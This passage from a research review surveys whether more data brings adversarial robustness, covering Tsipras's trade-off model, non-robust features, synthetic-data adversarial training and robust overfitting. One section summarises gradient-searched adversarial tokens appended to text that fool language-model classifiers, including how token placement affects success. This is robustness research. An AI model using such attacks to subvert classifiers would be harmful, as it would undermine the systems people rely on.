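CLIP's low robust accuracy is strong evidence that more photographs do not make an ordinarily trained network robust, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that robust learning needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every algorithm fails with too few examples, which leaves open whether a given algorithm succeeds with enough of them. The scarcity argument concerns training methods that aim at robustness, and ordinary training is not one of them.

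Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which this difference is decisive. Each label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong coordinate and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

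The strong coordinate matches the label with high probability, say *p* = 0.95. Each weak coordinate is almost pure noise because its mean, η, is tiny, but many of them together are very informative. With 3,072 weak coordinates and η = 0.072, a classifier that averages them and ignores the strong coordinate has a clean accuracy of about 99.997%.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by 2η, or 0.144, can move the average of every weak coordinate from η*y* to −η*y*. The same classifier is then right about 0.003% of the time. The strong coordinate is hardly affected, because flipping it would take a change of 2.

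The problem is not limited to that classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of at most δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate reaches 95% on both measures.

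The proof relies on some attacked inputs being indistinguishable from unmodified inputs of the other class. After the attack, an input of class +1 typically has a strong coordinate of +1 and weak coordinates centred on −η. An unmodified input of class −1 looks the same whenever its strong coordinate is wrong. The classifier has to give both inputs the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. Correct strong coordinates are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

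This argument does not involve the number of training examples. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out what a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, learns from the whole distribution, which amounts to infinite data. When it minimizes the ordinary loss, its clean accuracy is above 99% and its robust accuracy is below 1%. When only the objective changes, to the adversarial loss, both accuracies are 95%.

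More data produced robustness in the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds, where the average of each coordinate was twice the attacker's limit. But in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of each weak coordinate is only half the limit. Even a learner that knows this average exactly is vulnerable if it relies on those coordinates.

The model has drawn two objections. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes and argued from them that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in image classification. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in the model does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support this second objection. The altered panda still looks like a panda, but someone who knew the model's distribution would judge almost every attacked input to belong to the other class, because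 the evidence from the 3,072 shifted coordinates far outweighs that from the strong one.

Both objections weaken the case for an unavoidable trade-off, but the reply about objectives does not depend on the trade-off being unavoidable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar task that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier. Training with any standard loss function still leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the robust one.

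Some of the same behaviour appears in real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave such pixels none. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted it to the well-correlated pixels. When they varied the number of training images, they found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy if there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it if there were many. This would be expected if larger samples let an ordinary network exploit weak signals that adversarial training rules out.

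### Fragile features that predict the class

Natural images may not contain such weak but useful signals. The perturbations that fool a network might instead exploit accidents of its training set, in which case more data should remove them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an unusual experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. An image of a dog might now count as a cat for the network, though a person would still see a dog.
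3. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so that the whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person.
4. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

In one version they picked the target class at random. In another they used a fixed rule that gave every image in a class the same wrong label.

| Training data | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
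|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned patterns from the perturbations that also hold for unmodified images outside their training data. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. These features help predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse them.

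The fixed rule gives the more convincing result, despite the lower accuracy. With random targets, a perturbation might also slightly change the features that people recognize, and a network could learn from those changes. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect can account for a small part of the accuracy. With the fixed rule, the features that people recognize point to the wrong class throughout, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the test images.

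If the vulnerability came only from a small sample, the perturbations would contain mostly noise, and the new network would learn nothing useful from them. More photographs would not remove features that actually predict the class, and might help a network learn them better. But Ilyas and colleagues say that their results do not exclude other causes. They mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without non-robust features. No network could learn to classify ordinary images from those examples.

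It is less clear whether these features carry much information about the images themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on datasets of this kind without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, representations learned from the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of those learned from natural images under all four training methods, while representations learned from the non-robust features kept only 31% under the least favourable method. Li and colleagues concluded that the non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for a particular training method than to general information about the picture.

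This qualifies the account of Ilyas and colleagues by suggesting that the choice of training method affects which fragile patterns a network picks up. It does not bring back the small-sample explanation, because a shortcut that works on new test images is still not an accident of the training set.

Li and colleagues also challenged a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had used an adversarially trained network to generate a version of CIFAR-10 containing mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, which Ilyas and colleagues took as evidence that vulnerability is a property of the dataset. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of only 12.37%.

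### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Salvatore and colleagues approached the same problem by examining the inputs. For each class, they considered all possible images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including images that would never occur as photographs. To sample from this set, they started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping once it passed 90%.

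They then estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. For real photographs of one class it is about 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives somewhat higher figures for photographs, between 20 and 45. The sets that ordinary networks accept are vastly larger:

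| Model | Input values per image | Participation ratio of accepted inputs | Participation ratio of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, restricted to small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP at full resolution | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

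CLIP gives similarity scores instead of class probabilities, so the researchers required a score of at least 0.6. Real photographs that fit a simple description score only about 0.3. The generated images look like noise but score far higher for "a photo of a bedroom" than photographs of actual bedrooms typically do. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave sets of about the same dimension.

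A plausible reason that hundreds of millions of extra photographs do so little to reduce adversarial vulnerability is that ordinary training adjusts a network's outputs on natural images, which vary in relatively few directions. Even a very large set of photographs places few direct constraints on the network's outputs in other directions, where an attacker can search for adversarial examples.

If these oversized sets cause vulnerability, networks with smaller sets should be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found that the more robust ones had smaller sets. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, which is still about 25 times the ratio for photographs. Random starting points also lay farther from the smaller sets. ImageNet networks showed the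 same trends.

These results are correlations. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training method and data, and nobody changed the dimension of a set while holding everything else fixed. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs to change the initial noise only slightly before confidence passes 90%. The samples then stay close to pure noise, which varies in every direction, so the participation ratio is bound to be high. The ratio may therefore partly measure vulnerability rather than provide evidence of its cause.

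The researchers showed a causal connection only in a toy model, where the accepted set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^{2}$$

where *R* is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With *D* = 3,072, this distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. Higher dimension therefore does bring the set closer to every point. But an attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. The toy model gets the direction of the effect right, but it does not explain why such small perturbations are enough.

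Salvatore and colleagues consider their account compatible with the sample-complexity argument. They suggest the synthetic images used in robust training may help by bringing the accepted sets closer to the distribution of real images.

### Size and adversarial examples in language models

Language models provide a separate check on whether scale alone brings robustness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families to classify texts, for instance as spam or not spam. Their main attack appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text and uses gradients to search for the combination most likely to cause an error.

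The Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, so comparing them holds the pretraining data fixed. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against the largest, with 11.6 billion. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 models, trained on 18 trillion tokens, also showed no consistent benefit from size.

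Adversarial training was much more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked texts and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, so about 1,000 attacked texts were enough for a large improvement. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of all sizes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more computation in total. This suggests that the number of examples needed for robust learning depends on the model as well as the task. Part of the reduction may reflect a better starting point, because larger models that began with an advantage kept it during training but did not increase it.

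The robustness also depended on where the attacker put the tokens. The larger models kept most of their resistance, and the smaller ones kept less, when the attacker inserted the tokens shortly before the end of the text instead of appending them. No model, whatever its size, reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

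## What adversarial training gains from more images

Extra images do little to make a network robust if it is trained without adversarial examples. They help far more under adversarial training, where they have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than ten percentage points. The gain depends on which images are added and how long the network trains on them.

### Half a million extra photographs

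CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took another 500,000 images from that collection. They trained a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else, and used its scores to select 50,000 new images for each of the ten, leaving out any that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 then gave each new image a pseudo-label, its best guess at the class. Finally, they trained a second network adversarially on the old and new images together.

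This second network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the same training method without extra images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracy figures come from the PGD attacks of the time. Under AutoAttack, the two networks score 59.53% and 53.08% on RobustBench, which is a gain of about the same size.

Carmon and colleagues also gave the same 550,000 images to ordinary training. The resulting network had 96.4% clean accuracy but still 0% robust accuracy.

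It may seem odd that unlabelled images help so much. The reason lies in the training method, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that most of the later work also uses. Write *p*(*x*) for the class probabilities that the network assigns to image *x*. TRADES minimizes the average of

$$L(x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second penalizes the network if an attacker can shift its output, and measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. β sets the balance between the two terms. The label *y* appears only in the first term, so a network can learn to keep its output stable around an unlabeled image.

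On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, extra images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. A network adversarially trained on the 73,000 core images had a robust accuracy of 75.3% against perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding 531,000 more images raised this to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the 50,000 labels, but adding 500,000 extra images still made their network more robust than one trained on the fully labelled original set.

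The two-Gaussian model shows why wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm. Suppose the learner, which estimates θ by averaging *yx*, has *m* unlabelled examples and that a share *q* of its pseudo-labels *ŷ* are right. The right ones contribute +θ to the average and the wrong ones −θ, so roughly

$$w=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{y}_i x_i \approx (2q-1)\,\theta+\text{noise}$$

If 80% of the pseudo-labels are right, the learner gets 0.6θ, which points in the same direction as θ, and only the direction affects the classification. But the noise is now larger relative to the signal, so the learner needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times, as many examples to average it down to the same relative level. The proof by Carmon and colleagues works with as few as 58% correct pseudo-labels. Irrelevant images dilute the signal in the same way. If half of the extra images belong to neither class, the learner needs about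 four times as many in total.

Carmon and colleagues repeated the comparison using a defence with a mathematical guarantee, so that weak attacks could not explain any gain. The defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A sufficiently small perturbation provably cannot change that answer. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the extra images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

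### The same large network with and without them

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest like-for-like comparison for a large network. The network, WideResNet-70-16, is convolutional, with 70 layers and 267 million parameters. Its robust accuracy was 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% when trained with 500,000 extra photographs, a gain of 8.7 points.

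The two runs also differed in batch size and learning-rate schedule. The schedule is unlikely to explain the gain, because switching to the second schedule on a smaller network without extra images lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 47.49%.

Gowal and colleagues varied how long they trained that smaller network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters. An epoch here means processing 50,000 images, whatever their source.

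| Epochs | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, 500,000 extra photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.3 points |

The batch sizes differ here too, so the comparison is imperfect, but training beyond 200 epochs helped only with extra images. The gains then continued up to at least 400 epochs (800 epochs gave 56.98%). Extra images are valuable partly because they make longer training worthwhile, so an experiment that adds images without training longer can underestimate their value.

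Gowal and colleagues also varied the number of extra images. They ranked the Tiny Images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, then took the top 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89%, respectively. The drop between the last two is no larger than the typical variation between repeated runs.

These figures do not show that the network had enough data at 500,000 images. Each larger set reaches further down the ranking, so its additional images are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class. Selection also made a difference at a fixed size. The researchers' own 500,000 images gave 0.7 points more than the set from Carmon and colleagues, which a different classifier had selected from the same collection. Testing the effect of quantity alone requires images whose quality stays constant as their number grows.

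### Synthetic images made from the original 50,000

Generative models offer such a supply. In 2021, the Tiny Images collection was no longer an option for many researchers because its creators had withdrawn it over offensive content. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with images from a generative model that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. Their method has three steps:

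1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 original photographs.
2. Generate new images and let the classifier assign pseudo-labels to them.
3. Train a robust network adversarially on a mixture of original and synthetic images.

The most useful generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) largely kept this approach but switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model that can generate an image of a requested class, which serves as the label.

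The table shows how the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 developed, grouped by network. The results for 1 million DDPM images after 800 epochs, and for PreActResNet-18 with 1 million images, come from a separate 2021 paper on the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Network | Extra images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million synthetic | – | 56.66% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 58.50% |
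| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 200 | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | – | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 63.58% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 65.54% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 5 million, EDM | 800 | 67.92% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 70.69% |
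| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | – | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 50 million, EDM | 10,000 | 74.97% |

WideResNet-70-16 did slightly better with 100 million DDPM images than with half a million real photographs. With 50 million EDM images, it beat the real-photograph result by almost five points.

The success of adversarial training with generated images counts against the strong reading of the scarcity argument. The CIFAR-10 generators learned from the same 50,000 photographs used in direct adversarial training, so their output contains no new observations of cats or ships. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved covers every algorithm, including one that first fits a generative model to the sample and then trains on its output. If 50,000 photographs had been too few to reach 70% robust accuracy, no amount of generated data could have made up the shortfall.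 The photographs therefore contained enough information, but direct adversarial training failed to extract it.

A weaker version of the argument holds. A given training method may still need millions of inputs to produce a robust network, even if a generator can make them from a small sample. A diffusion model's design also builds in knowledge about images that the classifier lacks, and such knowledge can replace examples. But the shortage is then of training inputs for a particular method, and taking more photographs is only one way to relieve it.

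The synthetic images can even replace the originals. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 only on DDPM images, and it reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with an average of 54.44% for the same network trained only on real photographs. Wu and colleagues found the same for a vision transformer tested with 40-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 56.85% with only photographs, 73.56% with only synthetic images, and 73.77% with the best mixture, which was 90% synthetic.

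Pseudo-labels need not be very accurate here either. When Gowal and colleagues labelled 1 million DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74% accurate on real images, WideResNet-28-10 still reached 58.15%. With their usual 96% accurate classifier, it reached 60.73%.

### The gain from ten times as many images

Robust accuracy in the table above rises from 64.20% with 1 million images to 70.69% with 50 million on the same network. To compare such steps, it helps to express them as a gain per tenfold increase in the number of images *N*:

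$$\text{gain per tenfold}=\frac{A_2-A_1}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}$$

For this pair the formula gives 6.49/1.70, or 3.8 points. That figure greatly overstates the effect of quantity, because the second run also used a better generator and two and a half times as much training. Comparisons that change fewer things give much smaller gains for large datasets.

| Network and generator | Increase in synthetic images | Robust accuracy | Gain per tenfold | What else changed |
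|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, EDM, 400 epochs | 50,000 to 500,000 | 55.71% to 62.76% | 7.1 points | Nothing |
| WideResNet-28-10, EDM, 400 epochs | 500,000 to 5 million | 62.76% to 64.05% | 1.3 points | Image selection |
| WideResNet-28-10, EDM, 400 epochs | 5 million to 50 million | 64.05% to 64.53% | 0.5 points | Nothing |
| WideResNet-28-10, EDM, 1,600 epochs | 5 million to 50 million | 66.34% to 67.17% | 0.8 points | Nothing |
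| PreActResNet-18, older generators | 1 million to 100 million | 56.66% to 58.50% | 0.9 points | Training recipe |
| WideResNet-70-16, DDPM | 1 million to 100 million | 64.20% to 66.10% | 1.0 point | Training recipe, 2.5 times the epochs |
| WideResNet-70-16, EDM | 1 million to 50 million | 65.54% to 70.69% | 3.0 points | Image selection, batch size, 5 times the epochs |

For the first four rows, Wang and colleagues kept the network and the training length fixed. "Image selection" means generating five times as many images as needed and keeping those that a classifier scored highest. They did this for sets of up to 1 million images and left larger sets unfiltered.

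At 400 epochs, the first 500,000 synthetic images provided most of the benefit. The network reached 54.37% without synthetic images. The first 500,000 added 8.4 points, and the next 49.5 million added 1.8. Repeated runs with 1 million images varied by only about 0.12 points, so the small later gains are probably real.

Part of this flattening comes from the design of the experiment. Each epoch processed 15,000 original and 35,000 synthetic images, regardless of how many synthetic images were available, so 400 epochs drew about 14 million synthetic images. A network given 50 million never saw most of them, while one given 5 million saw each about three times. The gain from 5 million to 50 million, about half a point, therefore measures the benefit of seeing new images instead of repeating the same ones a few times.

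Longer training is a fairer test of large datasets because it uses more of their images. At 1,600 epochs, the network drew synthetic images 64 million times, enough to use most of the 50 million in the largest set. Robust accuracy was 66.34% with 5 million images, 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. The 0.8-point gain from 5 million to 50 million was larger than in the short runs, but almost all of it came from the increase to 20 million. For a network of this size, the number of images from this generator was no longer the main limit.

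Longer training brought much more. With a fixed set of 20 million images, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 63.69% at 400 epochs to 67.31% at 2,400. Without synthetic images, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even though the researchers kept the best version of the network from each run. The 3.0-point gain in the last row of the table therefore reflects both more data and more training, and nobody has published the runs that would separate the two effects for the larger network.

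Wu and colleagues set the current record by training a vision transformer on the same 50 million images that Wang and colleagues used. It reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, by which time it had trained on each synthetic image about eight times on average. This raised the record from 70.69% without any new images, and the transformer outperformed a convolutional network trained on six times as many.

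The apparent benefit of extra data also depends on the baseline. Without synthetic images, robust overfitting lowered the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 from 54.37% at its best point to 45.29% at the end of training. With 500,000 synthetic images, accuracy did not fall this way, and the network ended at 62.77%. The final networks differ by 17.5 points, but stopping the first run at its best point would have recovered about half of that with no extra data.

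### How much depends on the quality of the images

The two largest runs of WideResNet-70-16 on synthetic data give a fairly clean comparison between generators because both lasted 2,000 epochs with the same batch size, although the labels and some training settings differed. The run with 100 million DDPM images reached 66.10%. The run with 50 million images from EDM, the better generator, reached 70.69%, which is 4.6 points more with half as many images.

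On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, training on 1 million EDM images for 400 epochs gave 63.35%, while training on 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs had given 63.38%. EDM, the newer generator, made up for using one hundredth of the images and one fifth of the epochs.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in an image-recognition network's features. A lower FID means a closer match. The next table shows the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 trained with 1 million images from each source. The first six rows come from Gowal and colleagues, and the last two from Wang and colleagues, who made EDM's images worse by using fewer steps to remove the noise.

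| Source of 1 million extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Bell curve fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 63.35% |

For the images in the second row, Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate bell curve to the pixels of each class and drew random samples from it. The results are coloured blurs with no recognizable objects, but they still added almost a point. The researchers argue that a network with enough capacity can benefit from any images that cover the space around real ones, provided that the labels do not conflict. A network with limited capacity benefits more from images that look like the real ones.

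A lower (better) FID usually goes with higher robust accuracy, but StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than DDPM and gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy. To see why, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and checked whether each image's nearest neighbour was a training photograph, a test photograph or another generated image. For a perfect generator, the nearest neighbours would be split evenly among the three. DDPM came closest, with 29% training photographs, 29% test photographs and 42% generated images. For BigGAN, 70% of the nearest neighbours were other BigGAN images, a sign that its output was either too uniform or too far from real photographs.

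This lack of variety clearly affects training. A network trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images and 43% on real photographs. With DDPM images, the difference in robust accuracy between generated and real test images was less than six points. Training on a million images that are easy to classify robustly therefore helps far less than one would expect from that many images.

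The comparisons above change the generator as well as the image quality. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) compares images of different quality from a single generator. The researchers generated 6 million images with DDPM and ranked them by how easily a specially trained network could tell them from real photographs. They split the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. The model trained with the most realistic group scored up to 4 points higher than the one trained with the least realistic.

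At roughly one point per tenfold increase in data, gaining four points would take about ten thousand times as many images. Once a training set holds a few million images, improving their quality will therefore probably help more than adding more. Quality also has diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 sampling steps in EDM lowered FID from 2.48 to 1.82 but added only 0.5 points. Later work fitted scaling laws that combine quality, quantity and model size in one formula.

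### Near-duplicates of test images

Huge synthetic datasets may help because their images resemble the test images used to measure robustness. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the synthetic images are much more similar to the test images than the original training photographs are, judging by the features a network extracts. The test images with the closest synthetic counterparts also benefited most from the extra data. In some experiments, training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. The paper concludes that benchmark scores may overstate how well robustness carries over to new images.

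This undermines the idea that a network needs to train on tens of millions of images. If 1% is enough, most of the other 99% are redundant for this test set. The result also fits the flat curve in the fixed-length runs. One percent of 50 million images is 500,000, and Wang and colleagues obtained more than four-fifths of the total gain with that many images, chosen without looking at the test set.

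But nobody could have picked the best 1% in advance, because finding it requires the test images. A developer who does not know which inputs will arrive has to cover all the likely ones, and a large random sample is a simple way to do so. On this reading, quantity still matters, roughly as the scarcity argument would predict, because a larger training set is more likely to contain an image close to each future input.

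Whether the benchmark scores are inflated is a separate question. The CIFAR-10 generators never saw the test images, so the synthetic images' similarity to them is not leakage in the usual sense. Pan and colleagues attribute this similarity to the random generation of very many images. If they are right, new photographs of the same kind should also have close counterparts in the synthetic set, and robust accuracy on them should be about as high. Photographs from a different source might not have close counterparts, and robust accuracy on them could be considerably lower. Testing the leading models on newly collected images would show whether their robust accuracy holds up.

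This criticism applies less to the earlier results with real photographs. Carmon and colleagues excluded images close to the test set, and Gowal and colleagues removed duplicates of test images in 2020. The extra photographs still added 7 to 9 points. Some of the remaining images may have features similar to those of test images, but copies cannot explain the gain.

### Larger and harder datasets

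Extra images might help less when the original dataset is much larger than CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs, and the usual attack limit is 4/255. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million images generated by a DDPM to ImageNet and trained a ResNet-152.

| ResNet-152 on ImageNet | Without synthetic images | With 5 million synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.3 points |
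| 200 epochs | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.9 points |

The advantage of extra images shrank with longer training here, whereas on CIFAR-10 it grew. Doubling the training length without any new images raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points, more than the synthetic images did in either case. This suggests that the network could still learn from the real photographs and needed more training rather than more data. A smaller ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points from the synthetic images after 200 epochs, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to use them. The generator was also an early one, so these small gains may not hold for current generators.

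Training at a larger scale has since produced much higher robust accuracies on ImageNet. AdvXL, a 2024 project that ran adversarial training on datasets of about 1 million to 1 billion images, reached 71.0% at 4/255. A 2025 paper by a different Wu and colleagues reached 71.54% using synthetic data. Both results are more than 25 points above the ResNet-152's. But they combine the effects of data, model and training method, so they do not give a gain per tenfold increase in data that can be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures.

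The clearest sign that new photographs can help comes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 small images in 200 classes. At 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 21.56% without extra images. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of EDM, adding 1 million synthetic images from each and keeping the training length the same. Images from the version trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy to 23.40%, while images from the version trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

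The second generator had learned from more than ten times as many real photographs, and the classifier benefited indirectly. One would expect this if 100,000 photographs were too few to train a good generator for 200 classes. However, TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have seen some of the test pictures, which would exaggerate its advantage.

CIFAR-100 has 500 photographs per class, the same as TinyImageNet, but a generator trained on CIFAR-100 alone worked very well. The robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose from 30.03% to 38.69% with 1 million EDM images, and to 42.67% with 50 million and longer training. Gowal and colleagues had reached only 36.88% in 2020 with extra real photographs. Whether a dataset is too small therefore depends on both the number of photographs per class and how much a generator can learn from them. Learning is probably harder from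 TinyImageNet's larger and more varied pictures.

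## Errors on the training images themselves

The second premise of the scarcity argument is that training finds a network that is robust on its training images. This holds for some training runs but not others. When it fails, an attacker can fool the network on images it was trained on, and a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation. More images would give the network more to fit, with no clear reason why it should fit them better.

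### Networks can fit small training sets

On CIFAR-10, the premise can hold almost completely, as Schmidt and colleagues' network already suggested. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, ran AutoAttack on the first 1,000 training and first 1,000 test images. After 150 epochs of adversarial training at 8/255, a ResNet-18 had a robust training error of 10.7% and a robust test error of 62.8%. With a smoother activation function (GeLU), the robust training error was 3.2%, but the robust test error was still 61.1%.

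A stronger attack might fool more of the training images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, avoided this problem by using networks whose output can't change by more than the input does. If such a network scores the correct class more than √2·ε above every other class, no perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change its answer. They trained two of these networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without the usual random cropping and flipping of images. Both fitted the training set robustly, and one was provably robust on almost all training images even for perturbations of length 1. Both did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. (An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so this is a weaker threat model than the usual one.)

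Another of their experiments suggests how a network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. They split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 directions contain about 72% of the variation. A network using only these could be provably robust on 97% of the training images, but an ordinary network using them reached only about 43% clean accuracy on test images. The directions after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network using only those reached about 85% clean test accuracy. The directions with the most variation are therefore enough to memorize the training images robustly, but much of what helps with new images varies so little that an attacker can overwrite it.

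Prach and Lampert concluded that network capacity is not the current bottleneck. They limited this conclusion to the present amount of data because a network that can fit 50,000 images may not be able to fit a far larger set. They also found that doubling the training set while holding the total amount of training constant raised provable robust accuracy by about 5 points.

### Robust overfitting

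Fitting the training images this closely makes the network worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked its errors under a ten-step PGD attack. Robust test error fell to 43.2% just after they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They found this robust overfitting on every dataset they tried.

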